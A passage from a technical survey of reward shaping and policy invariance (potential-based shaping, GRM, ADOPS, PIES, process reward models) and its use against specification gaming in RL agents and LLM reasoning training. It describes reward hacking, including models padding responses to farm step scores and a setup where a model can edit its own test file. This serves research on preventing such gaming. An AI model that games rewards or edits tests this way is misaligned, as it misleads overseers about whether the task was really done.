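using the latest estimates of Φ. Once these are accurate, Φ(s, a) equals −R†(s, a) plus the average of γΦ(s′, a′), so F averages exactly R†. The designer seems to get the reward they wrote and the potential-based guarantee as well.

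One experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with a bonus for every move right or down, towards the goal. Agents given the unconverted bonus got worse over 100 episodes because they found a loop that let them collect it repeatedly. Agents given the converted bonus learned much faster than agents given no bonus.

But F can't, in general, both average to R† and preserve the optimal policy. If it averages to R†, the agent is in effect training on R + R†, whose optimal policy may differ from R's. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the error in Harutyunyan and colleagues' proof. The proof

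 relies on shaping lowering each action value by the initial potential Φ₀(s, a), which Harutyunyan and colleagues set to zero. That is true only for the agent's first action; at a later step t, shaping lowers the value by the current estimate Φₜ(s, a). Because this potential depends on the action as well as the state, it can lower some actions' values more than others and so change which action is best.

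In the two-cell example, let γ be 0.99 and the bonus for stepping from A into B be 0.2, and suppose the agent currently finishes whenever it is in B. One trip back to A would collect one bonus, worth 0.198 after discounting, so Φ is −0.198 for stepping back and 0 for finishing. The shaped value of stepping back is then 0.980 + 0.198 = 1.178, compared with 1 for finishing, so the agent has the same incentive to loop as with the original bonus.

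Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the problem in a 2 × 2 grid with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. Agents with potential-based advice did not settle on the shortest route, even with more random exploration. Adding Φₜ back when the agent compares its actions restored the optimum, but with good advice, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents without any. The correction removes the shaping, but because Φ keeps changing, it uses a later and more negative estimate than the one that shaped the reward. This slightly discourages the agent from following good advice.

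### Steering the agent's choices instead

Behboudian and colleagues then proposed policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES, which leaves the task reward unchanged. The agent learns Q from the task reward and, separately, Φ from −R†. When it isn't exploring at random, it takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the agent acts on its task values alone, so the advice can't affect the policy it eventually learns. In the larger grid and a pole-balancing task, an agent using PIES with good advice learned faster than an agent without advice. In the 2 × 2 grid, PIES also recovered from bad advice.

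But the value of C depended on the advice. In the small grid, they tried several values for each kind of advice and chose C = 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know whether a generated reward is good can't choose C this way. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that a fixed schedule can waste samples on bad advice and drop good advice too early.

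The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because almost any guidance leaves the final policy unchanged if enough ordinary training follows it. PIES offers no protection if training stops while ξ is still high, and little if it stops soon after ξ reaches zero.

### Taking each bonus back

The next group of methods came out of work on exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states or seeing things it can't yet predict. These bonuses can distract the agent. In a well-known example, an agent stops exploring a maze to watch a television showing random images.

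*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* introduces a conversion of the same name, abbreviated PBIM. The agent keeps each bonus Fₜ until the last step of the episode, step N − 1, when it receives

F′ = −(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

The divisions by γ make up for the delay, so the discounted bonuses and the final penalty add up to zero. At any point in the episode, the bonuses and penalty still to come therefore equal the negative of the bonuses already collected, adjusted for discounting. The next action can't change that total, so the added rewards don't affect which action is best.

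This argument requires that a bonus not depend on anything the agent does later in the episode, a condition the paper calls "future-agnostic". Most exploration bonuses satisfy it. An exception is empowerment, which rewards states according to how much the agent's future actions could influence what happens. The episode also has to end, because otherwise the agent keeps all the bonuses it has collected.

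Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), from the same paper, allows earlier repayment:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σᵢ₌₀ᵗ γⁱ⁻ᵗ m(t, i) Fᵢ.

m(t, i) is the share of the bonus from step i that the conversion subtracts from the agent's reward at step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and none can be subtracted before the agent receives that bonus. The proof is similar to the one for PBIM, which is the special case where all bonuses are subtracted at the last step. A simple family of conversions subtracts each bonus after a delay of D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner.

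Take the two cells again, with γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 0.27 for stepping from A into B. An agent starts in B, loops twice and then finishes:

| Step | Move | Original bonus | GRM with D = 1 | PBIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | A to B | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | B to A | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | A to B | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 4 | B to finish | 0 | −0.30 | −0.67 |
| | Discounted total | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

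Discounted to the start of the episode, the first bonus is worth 0.9 × 0.27 = 0.243, and the amount GRM later deducts for it is worth −0.81 × 0.30 = −0.243, so the two cancel. PBIM instead deducts both bonuses at the end, 0.30 for the second and 0.37 for the first, which is larger because that bonus came earlier. The task reward for finishing at step 4 is worth 0.66. With the original bonuses, the episode is worth 1.10, more than the 1 for finishing at once. Either conversion reduces its value to 0.66.

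With a delay of one step, GRM gives the same rewards here as a potential of 0.3 for cell B, except that an agent starting in B receives no penalty the first time it leaves.

### Delay and learning speed

The delay doesn't affect the optimal policy, but it strongly affects learning. The bonuses guide an agent only while its value estimates are wrong, because accurate estimates would include the later repayment that cancels the bonuses. A long delay makes the repayment harder to predict, which the paper considers an advantage. But a large penalty at the end can also teach the agent that the later parts of an episode are bad. The normalized version of each method reduces this effect by subtracting a running average from every bonus.

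The paper tested the conversions on DoorKey-8×8, the key-and-door task in which one of Haiku's functions led an agent to walk in circles. The bonus here was α/n for the nth visit to a position in an episode, with separate counts for visits with and without the key. At high settings of α and γ, the agent gains by wasting time on the way to the goal. These are the results for α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, where an episode lasts at most 640 steps:

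| Added reward | Training steps to converge | Average episode length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not converge | 634.8 |
| Original bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM, normalized | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| PBIM, not normalized | Did not converge | 634.7 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalized | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 10, not normalized | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalized | 1.67 million | 37.5 |
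| GRM, D = 1, not normalized | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

The original bonus got agents to the goal, but by a slow route. GRM still helped agents explore and removed most of the delay. All the conversions have the same optimal policies, yet agents trained with one never learned the task, and agents trained with another still took about 51 steps. The results seem to come from one training run per row, with 16 parallel copies of the environment, so small differences between rows mean little.

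A second test used a small grid with a cliff, where agents without a bonus found the 13-step optimal route in about 500 episodes. Agents with an unconverted exploration bonus took about 4,000 episodes to reach similar scores. Both GRM versions with D = 1 ended on the optimal route in all ten runs.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried the same conversions on a much harder problem, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Points are so rare that agents need an exploration bonus to score consistently, and the researchers used random network distillation.

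With PBIM, the agents stood still at every step and never scored, although each version was run only once. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and the discount factor for bonuses was 0.99, so cancelling the first bonus at the end of an episode that long takes a penalty more than 10¹⁹ times as large as the bonus. Forbes and colleagues observed penalties of roughly this size.

GRM worked best with D = 1, but over ten runs each, both the normalized version (p = 0.009) and the unnormalized version (p = 0.031) scored significantly lower than the unconverted bonus. PIES, which fades the bonus out, did well early on, but its scores dropped sharply as the weight approached zero halfway through training and never recovered. The weight here shrank the bonus in the reward, which is slightly different from the method of Behboudian and colleagues, where it shrinks the advice in the agent's choice of action.

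### Correcting a bonus only when it changes the ranking

Forbes and colleagues argue that GRM is more restrictive than necessary because it makes the total bonus independent of the agent's actions. For example, adding a second copy of the task reward would also preserve the optimal policy, even though the copy's total depends on every action. GRM would convert that copy into a term whose total no action can change, discarding useful information.

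Their own method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping or ADOPS, changes a bonus only when the bonus would reverse a comparison between an action and the current policy. It needs separate value estimates for the task reward (Q_E and V_E) and for the bonus (V_I). The agent receives F + F₂, where

F₂ = min(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F − ε) if Q_E < V_E,

F₂ = max(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F) if Q_E ≥ V_E,

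and ε is a very small positive number. The value of an action with its bonus is Q_E + F + γV_I(s′), and the value of the current policy is V_E + V_I. If the action is worse for the task but looks at least as good once the bonus counts, F₂ lowers it to just below the current policy. If the action is at least as good for the task but looks worse with the bonus, F₂ raises it until the two are equal.

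Suppose an agent in cell B always finishes, with γ = 0.9 and the bonus of 0.27. Finishing is worth 1. Stepping back once is worth 0.81 for the task plus 0.243 in bonuses, or 1.053 in total. ADOPS subtracts just over 0.053 from the reward for stepping back, which makes finishing the best choice again.

Suppose the agent loops forever, which is worth 1.28 in bonuses but earns no task reward. Finishing earns more task reward, so ADOPS raises the value of finishing from 1 to 1.28, which only matches looping. An agent that never tries finishing therefore has no reason to switch, so the proof assumes that a learner won't settle on such a policy. If the agent finishes even occasionally, finishing becomes strictly better than looping. Under this assumption, ADOPS doesn't require episodes to end or bonuses to be future-agnostic.

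Accurate value estimates are the harder requirement to meet. If the agent in the first example wrongly estimates the task value of stepping back as 1.1, ADOPS treats stepping back as an improvement and leaves the incentive to loop in place. Forbes and colleagues argue that bounded errors in the estimates have bounded effects. But designers add dense rewards because the agent rarely earns the task reward, so it has little from which to learn task values.

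A variant called ADOPES phases in the correction as the estimates improve during training, multiplying F₂ by a weight that rises from 0 to 1. In 20 runs each, ADOPS and both versions of ADOPES scored far higher than PIES in Montezuma's Revenge. Only the standard version of ADOPES was significantly better than the original bonus (p = 0.038). Because this was one of three comparisons with that baseline, it is modest evidence of an improvement, though the result is much better than the losses from the earlier conversions. The scores measure how well agents learned, not whether the correction preserved the optimal policy.

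### Potentials that depend on what the agent has learned

Exploration is valuable because of what the agent learns, which a potential based only on its current position can't express. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define the potential over the agent's history h, which is every state, action and reward it has seen so far. The shaping term is γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁). A BAMDP (Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process) is a model in which the state includes this history and a learning algorithm counts as a policy.

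Their exact guarantee is that adding such a term does not change which learning algorithms are optimal when an outer system trains an algorithm to learn well across many tasks. They tested this on a choice between two levers that paid out 10% and 90% of the time, with ten pulls per task. The potential was the number of pulls of whichever lever paid out first, and it helped the outer system discover the best strategy sooner. When they used the same number directly as a reward, the resulting agents stuck with the first lever that paid out, even if it was the 10% lever.

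For an ordinary agent learning one task, the guarantee is weaker. The potential must have an upper limit and never decrease during training. Then, for any tolerance ε, there is a point in training after which every policy that is optimal under the shaped reward comes within ε of the best possible task return. This is because the potential can eventually rise only slightly, so no policy can gain much by increasing it further. The theorem doesn't say when that point comes, and before it, a policy that is optimal under the shaped reward can be wrong for the task.

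Lidayan and colleagues demonstrated this with Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to climb one slope to gain enough momentum to reach a goal on the other. Each step gives a reward of −1. When they rewarded distance from the bottom directly, agents learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting that reward. Using the distance as an ordinary potential preserved the optimal policy but didn't help, possibly because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back. When the potential was instead a smoothed record of the greatest distance reached, agents learned to reach the goal sooner, since rolling back no longer lowered the potential.

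If such a potential is positive at the end of an episode, it gives the agent an incentive to finish early, which is fine in Mountain Car but not in a task where failure ends the episode. Setting the final potential to zero would remove this incentive, but the agent would then gain nothing from what it learned in that episode. Lidayan and colleagues criticize PBIM for the same reason, since information doesn't lose its value when an episode ends.

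### Applying the conversions to generated rewards

These papers tested their conversions on exploration bonuses, hand-written advice and simple measures of progress. None tested its conversion on reward code written by a language model, although versions of GRM and ADOPS exist for the reasoning steps of language models.

Adding GRM to generated code would take only a few lines, which would subtract the task reward from the function's output, store the remainder, and take it back one step later. Haiku's bonus of 0.02 for every forward step in DoorKey-8×8 would then give the agent 0.02 once and take away about 0.0002 on each further step, for a discounted total of zero. The agent would gain nothing by walking in circles, but the bonus would also give it almost no guidance. A bonus for reaching a milestone would still stand out for one step. Researchers have already run GRM on this task, so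 a natural next experiment would be to try it with the generated functions that failed there.

GRM's guarantee doesn't apply if a vision-language model scores each step after watching the whole episode, because the early scores can depend on later actions. Neither GRM nor ADOPS works when the generated reward replaces the task reward, because both need a separate task reward.

Like potentials, the conversions cancel penalties that the designer wants, such as one for knocking over a mug on the way to the microwave. GRM would offset the penalty on a later step. With accurate estimates, ADOPS would lower the reward for the slower, careful route. A language model usually combines hints about how to succeed and penalties for unwanted behavior in one sum, so someone has to separate them and move the penalties into the task reward before converting the rest.

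## Step-by-step rewards in training language models

Developers who train language models to reason must also choose between sparse and dense rewards. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action adds the next token (a word or part of a word). Work on reasoning often treats a whole step, such as one line of a calculation, as a single action. Transitions are deterministic because each action only appends text to the state. Responses have a finite length, so developers commonly set the discount factor γ to 1.

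The task reward is often a verifiable reward. A program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs tests on generated code, and gives one reward for the whole response. A process reward model makes the reward dense by scoring each step.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used automatic labels to train a model that scores each step of a solution. A language model tried eight times to complete the solution from each step, and the step was labeled correct if any attempt reached the right answer. The trained model's score estimates how promising a partial solution is, so it would make a natural potential for reward shaping. But trainers often add the score itself to the reward at every step.

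Gao and colleagues gave a right answer a weight of 5 and each step score a weight of 1. With those weights, a long wrong response can earn more than a short right one:

| Response | Steps | Score per step | Sum of step scores | Reward for the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 5 | 7.7 |
| Long and wrong | 10 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 |

Because γ is 1, later scores count in full, and every further step adds another 0.8 until the response reaches its length limit. Each step makes the text longer, so the model can't return to an earlier state as the agent in the two-cell example did, and it pads its response instead.

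This also changes how to check whether step rewards have the potential-based form. Only one sequence of steps leads to any given text, so we can define the potential of a partial response as the sum of the scores it has received so far. Each score then equals the difference between two consecutive potentials. Any scoring rule that depends only on the text so far passes this check, including the one in the table. The table's rule fails only the requirement that the terminal potential be zero, which would make the last step subtract 8.0 from the long response's total and 2.7 from the short one's. For a language model, the relevant check is therefore how much step reward remains in the total when the response ends.

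### Summed scores and the Delta correction

Gao and colleagues saw this padding when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. In one response about a number sequence, the first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. A long run of steps followed, each with just a single word or an emoji, and some scored as low as 0.12. The scores added up to 146.42, which takes more than 140 steps. Because scores were never negative, even a meaningless step increased the total.

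They proposed two corrections. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so a step can lose reward but not gain any. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. If the scores are P₁, P₂, …, P_K, the step rewards add up to

(P₁ − P₂) + (P₂ − P₃) + … + P_{K−1} = P₁,

with no step reward for the last step, which the answer reward covers. Padding no longer pays, but the score of the first step stays in the total. With Gao and colleagues' weights this is fairly harmless, because a first step can earn at most 1 and a right answer earns 5. It only favors some right answers over others.

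Delta can have a larger effect in training. Many algorithms credit a step with the sum of rewards from that step onward, which under Delta is P_k plus the answer reward. A step that scores 0.5 higher therefore offsets a ten-percentage-point drop in the chance of a right answer. The exact potential-based form instead rewards step k with P_k − P_{k−1} and sets the final potential to zero. The shaping rewards from step k onward then add up to −P_{k−1}, regardless of what the model writes at step k or later.

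These are the accuracies on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, in percent:

| Reward | Choosing the likeliest token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Right answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Right answer and summed step scores | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Right answer and Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Right answer and Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Right answer, Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

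The figures for summed scores come from the first of five passes through the data, because accuracy fell sharply later on. Delta prevents that collapse, but compared with rewarding only the answer, it adds just 0.1 points in one column and 0.9 in the other. There is one figure per reward, so gaps this small could be noise. Once the model could no longer exploit the step scores, they improved accuracy little beyond what the answer check achieved.

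### Using the worst step instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, also blame the sum. When people use a process reward model to pick the best of several finished responses, they usually judge each response by its lowest-scoring step. Cheng and colleagues train on the same quantity. If step w has the lowest score, every step up to w gets that score as its return, and later steps get zero. In practice they approximate this by multiplying each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

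r\*ᵢ = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T).

As the temperature T approaches zero, only the lowest score remains.

They illustrate the difference with an incorrect response from training, with three planning steps followed by six solution steps. With summed scores, the first step receives a credit of 2.54, so training makes such planning more likely. With the reweighted scores, the same step receives −0.14, and the first incorrect step receives the largest penalty, −0.32. Models trained on summed scores learned to plan without solving the problem, and their training collapsed at the start. With the minimum, training on step scores alone did about as well as training on verifiable rewards and took 30% as many training steps.

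The minimum step score is a replacement reward, so the theorem on shaping doesn't cover it. It removes the benefit of padding, because adding another good step can't raise the minimum. But unless the trainer also rewards correct answers, a wrong response whose steps all score 0.95 still beats a correct one with a step at 0.9. The minimum also doesn't discourage very short responses, which have fewer chances of a low score. Two of the three kinds of reward hacking that Cheng and colleagues observed were responses with one step or none. Their best model, trained on step scores supplemented with 10% verifiable rewards, averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

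### Comparing totals in stored responses

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models on Verifiable Rewards* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts GRM and ADOPS, the two conversions originally built for exploration bonuses, to reasoning steps. It tests both on the VersaPRM dataset, which has about 84,000 responses to 5,750 prompts from a broad multiple-choice benchmark. Each step is labeled 1 if good and −1 if poor, and each response is marked right or wrong.

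For every prompt, they found the response with the highest total of step and answer rewards. They then sorted all the responses into four categories:

- true positives: right, with the highest total for the prompt
- true negatives: wrong, with a lower total
- false positives: wrong, with the highest total
- false negatives: right, with a lower total.

Several responses can share the highest total. The rates are percentages of all responses:

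| Category | Original step reward | Delta | GRM | ADOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 7.4 | 51.6 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| True negatives | 44.6 | 34.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| False positives | 3.2 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| False negatives | 44.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

False positives matter more than false negatives. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, prove that every policy optimal for the process reward is also optimal for the outcome if and only if, at every point, the best actions for the process reward are among the best for the outcome. Of the two errors, only a false positive breaks this condition, though a false negative still breaks policy invariance.

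Many of the original reward's false negatives were probably correct answers that scored lower than another correct answer with more good steps, which doesn't reduce accuracy. Its false positives made up only 3.2% of all responses, but they were 30% of the responses with the highest total reward for their prompt, a group that made up 10.6% of all responses.

Delta's 13.5% probably overstates the danger. With these labels and a reward of 1 for a right answer, the Delta total for a response of two or more steps is 2 if the response is right and its first step is good, 1 if it is wrong but starts with a good step, 0 if it is right but starts with a bad step, and −1 if it is wrong and starts with a bad step. A wrong response can therefore score highest only if no right response to the same prompt starts with a good step. Any right responses to that prompt would then be false negatives, but the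 dataset has only about 500 of those. With roughly 15 responses per prompt, they can't account for all of the more than 11,000 false positives.

Many of the false positives must therefore come from prompts with no right response in the data. A model in training might still find a right response, which would usually earn a higher total reward than the wrong ones. GRM avoids these cases because the comparison uses the highest positive total, and under GRM a wrong response totals zero.

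### How the two corrections work

The new form of GRM subtracts the response's average step reward from each step reward:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − F̄, where F̄ = (F₁ + … + F_N)/N.

The corrected rewards add up to F₁ + … + F_N − N·F̄ = 0. For example, step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.7 and become 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4. The total reward for a response is therefore its answer reward, and the step scores can only move credit between steps. GRM's zero error rates follow from this arithmetic and would be the same for any dataset.

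The simplified ADOPS keeps more of the original scores. It uses a reference level U, the highest total of step rewards obtained from the current point, or zero if that total is negative. It raises a right response's total to U if it is lower, and reduces a wrong response's total to just below U + 1 if it is U + 1 or more. The right response also receives 1 for its answer, so it always scores higher than the wrong one. In the padding example, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, U would be 8. The short right response would rise from 3.7 to 9, and the long wrong one would stay at 8.

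Forbes and colleagues analyzed stored responses and did not train a model. Their results show which responses each reward ranks highest, but not whether a model learns faster or more accurately with the corrected rewards.

Training may also be less safe than the ranking suggests, because GRM's average depends on steps the model hasn't written yet. Suppose a model has written nine steps that each scored 0.5. It can finish correctly with one more step scored 0.9, or write nine more steps scored 0.9 and get the answer wrong:

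| Continuation | Average score | Reward from step 10 onward | Reward for the whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, right answer | 0.54 | 0.36 + 1 = 1.36 | 1 |
| Nine steps, wrong answer | 0.70 | 9 × 0.20 = 1.80 | 0 |

The right answer earns more reward over the whole response. But an algorithm that credits each step only with the rewards from that step onward would favor the padding, because it leaves out how the extra high-scoring steps lower the rewards for the first nine steps. An algorithm that uses only each response's total wouldn't favor the padding, but the step rewards would cancel out and give it no guidance. A trainer using this form has to check how the algorithm assigns credit as well as what the rewards add up to.

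### Systems that appeal to the theorem

Several 2026 papers cite Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem in support of their step rewards. Most of them train models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

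In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model that can write code to crop or enlarge part of an image before answering a question about it. The model gives a short answer before the code runs and another afterwards. A checker scores each answer 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and the added reward is the second score minus the first. If the model writes its answer early, both scores change together, so the added reward does not increase.

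Feng and colleagues point out that this has the form of a potential difference, but they call the comparison "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee" because they normalize the rewards within groups instead of applying them step by step, and because a short answer only approximates the value of a state.

They are right not to claim more, because the difference doesn't cancel over a response. A model that is wrong before using the tool and right afterwards earns 2, while one that is right throughout earns 0, so the reward favors holding back a correct first answer. Suppose all eight responses in a group end up right and only one was wrong at first. The accuracy rewards are equal and cancel, but normalization gives that one response an advantage of about 2.5 from the added reward, or about 0.4 after multiplying by the reward's weight of 0.15. The published results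 give no sign that the model learned to do this. Its responses got shorter during training, and it answered faster than comparable models.

The experiments do support taking the difference between the two scores. Feng and colleagues report an average accuracy on five benchmarks of 72.0% with the difference and 67.5% with the sum. The model trained on the sum improved fastest at first, but ended with a lower accuracy reward than one trained on the final answer alone.

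*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses step rewards based on feedback from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called tactics, and Lean reports which ones contain errors. If the whole proof is valid, every tactic receives a reward of 1. If the proof fails, tactics before the first error receive −0.05 and the rest receive −0.1.

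Kim and Yun show that, for any one proof, some potential produces these rewards. But a potential has to give each state the same number in every proof. If the potential is zero at the end, a valid proof with five tactics requires a starting potential of −5, while a failed proof with its first error at the third tactic requires 0.4. Both proofs start from the same theorem, so no single potential fits both. Kim and Yun state that they use potential-based shaping only to interpret their rewards and claim no formal guarantee.

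Kim and Yun use a different safeguard. Lean checks whether each proof is valid, and every valid proof earns a positive total reward while every failed one earns a negative total. Summing the rewards would still favor longer valid proofs, but Kim and Yun credit each tactic only with its own reward, and average proof length stayed stable. With 64 attempts per problem, their best model solved 59.2% of MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, compared with 57.9% after training on validity alone. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, both models solved 19.0%.

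Two other papers do claim policy invariance, but both leave a score for the finished response in the total reward. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) defines its shaping reward as the change in a "thinking reward" from one piece of text to the next. The prompt has a thinking reward of zero, so the changes add up to the thinking reward of the complete response. The paper presents this as a convenience, since the trainer then needs to score only finished responses. But two responses to the same prompt can have different scores, so the shaping can change which one is best. If the largest possible bonus is smaller than the reward for a right answer, right answers still score higher than wrong ones, but this follows from the sizes of the rewards, not from the theorem.

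Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes the same mistake with a method called MeRLa. The base reward comes from a model of human preferences, and a small network adds a score for the whole response, multiplied by 0.3. Chu writes this score as a sum of differences in potential and argues that it doesn't depend on the policy because the sum depends only on the first and last states. But the last state is the response, which the policy generates. If one response has a base reward of 1.0 and an added score of 0.2, and another has 0.9 and 0.8, their totals are 1.06 and 1.14, so the second response now ranks higher.

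Chu says the guarantee is exact only when a "conservation loss", which measures the distance from the potential-based form, is zero. This loss was 0.0034 at the end of training. Even a loss of zero wouldn't establish the guarantee, because with γ = 1 any score for a complete response can be written as a sum of differences. Chu also trains the network to rank preferred responses above rejected ones, which is impossible with a term that has the same total for every response.

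MeRLa reached 53.4% accuracy on MATH, compared with 44.5% for GRPO on the base reward. The added score may well be a useful reward, but then the improvement could come from changing the objective, which the theorem is supposed to rule out.

*HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language-model agent, correctly sets the final potential to zero in its shaping theorem. It also proves that bonuses for particular patterns of action can change the optimum. Its experiments set every potential to zero and reward only the quality of the final result, so they don't test whether shaping helps.

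### Training with an outcome-preserving reward

The experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closest of these to a controlled comparison. They built a task in which a model has to identify a hidden target and can call tools that return uncertain evidence. Each call uses up part of a budget, and a right answer earns less the more the model has spent. The task is small enough to solve exactly, so they can compare the trained model's choices with the best ones.

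Wu and colleagues trained models on outcome rewards and on several process rewards, including a potential-based reward, which preserves the best actions, as a control. A short-sighted process reward might score a tool call using only the latest piece of evidence, even when earlier evidence makes the call unnecessary. Models trained on different rewards learned different decision rules. When the researchers brought the process reward closer to the outcome's ranking of actions, the models' choices moved in the same direction. The differences also appeared in a pretrained language model and persisted when they reworded the task.

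## What preserving the optimal policy does and does not do against specification gaming

A potential-based term gives an agent no incentive to do anything the task reward doesn't already favor, however bad the potential is. Using one would have removed the incentive for Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle-riding agent to ride in circles and for Gao and colleagues' language model to pad its answers. A designer can therefore use a language model's scores without trusting its judgment, as long as the code that turns those scores into rewards is correct.

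### Unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal reason to want this protection. They call two rewards hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. An agent that increases its training reward then never loses task reward by doing so, even if it never reaches the optimum.

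Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A reward for only the attic and the bedroom forms an unhackable pair with the true reward. A reward for only the attic doesn't, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the true reward ranks higher.

The safe case depends on the robot making a fixed choice. The main theorem covers all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. Two rewards are unhackable over this set only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically.

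To see why randomness matters, suppose an agent chooses once between three routes:

| Policy | Task reward | Generated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Route 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Route 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Route 1 a quarter of the time, otherwise route 3 | 1.5 | 1.875 |

The first three rows contain no reversal, since the generated reward only erases the difference between routes 2 and 3. The last row does, because the random policy earns more generated reward but less task reward than always taking route 2. A similar reversal happens whenever two rewards put a policy at different points between the best and the worst. Route 2 is halfway between routes 3 and 1 in task reward but no better than route 3 in generated reward. Any mixture of routes 1 and 3 that takes route 1 sometimes, but less than half the time, therefore ranks below route 2 in task reward and above it in generated reward.

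Route 1 is best under both rewards, so this generated reward has policy invariance, but the pair is still hackable. An agent that moves from route 2 to the random policy gains training reward but loses task reward. Potential-based shaping rules this out because it preserves the whole ranking of policies. In a fixed environment, the only other kinds of change that do so are positive scaling and redistribution over next states. Neither changes which actions have a nonzero expected reward, so potential-based shaping is the only one of the three that can make a sparse reward dense in expectation. This is the best theoretical argument for the constraint.

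Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for all policies within any fixed distance of the best return, so looking only at good policies doesn't avoid the problem. In the example, an agent that takes route 1 98% of the time and route 2 otherwise earns 2.98 in task reward and 2.97 in generated reward. An agent that takes route 1 98.5% of the time and route 3 otherwise earns 2.97 and about 2.98. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, but choosing the second policy loses only 0.01 in task reward, and the definition doesn't distinguish such a loss from a disastrous one.

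For finite sets of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment, the result is weaker. Every reward then has at least one unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out a missing condition, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. These counts record how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. With only two policies, the counts always lie on a line, and two rewards that each favor one of the policies must either agree or conflict.

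The result for finite policy sets shows that a safe partner reward exists, but gives no reason to think a language model will write it. It also doesn't cover the stochastic policies that many algorithms use during training. A guarantee over a small set can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves one for two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for a repaired reward. If the optimal policy earns more repaired reward than the reference policy, it also earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. But this guarantee doesn't cover the intermediate policies produced during training.

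A hackable pair won't necessarily lead to specification gaming. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict", partly because it counts policies that training is very unlikely to find. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which agents gamed hand-built proxy rewards in five of nine settings. So the theorem supports potential-based terms as a precaution, but it doesn't predict how often other terms will cause harm.

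### Flaws in the task reward

Potential-based shaping also preserves flaws in the task reward. The theorem applies to the task reward paired with a hypothetical reward that fully expresses what the designer wants. This pair is hackable unless both rewards rank all policies the same way or one of them is trivial. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task can't avoid conflict with broad human values.

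*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes this gap easy to measure. A language model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It can edit both the file that contains its answer and the file that contains the tests. The training reward depends mainly on whether the tests pass. The researchers separately check whether the expression solves the original problem, and keep that result out of training.

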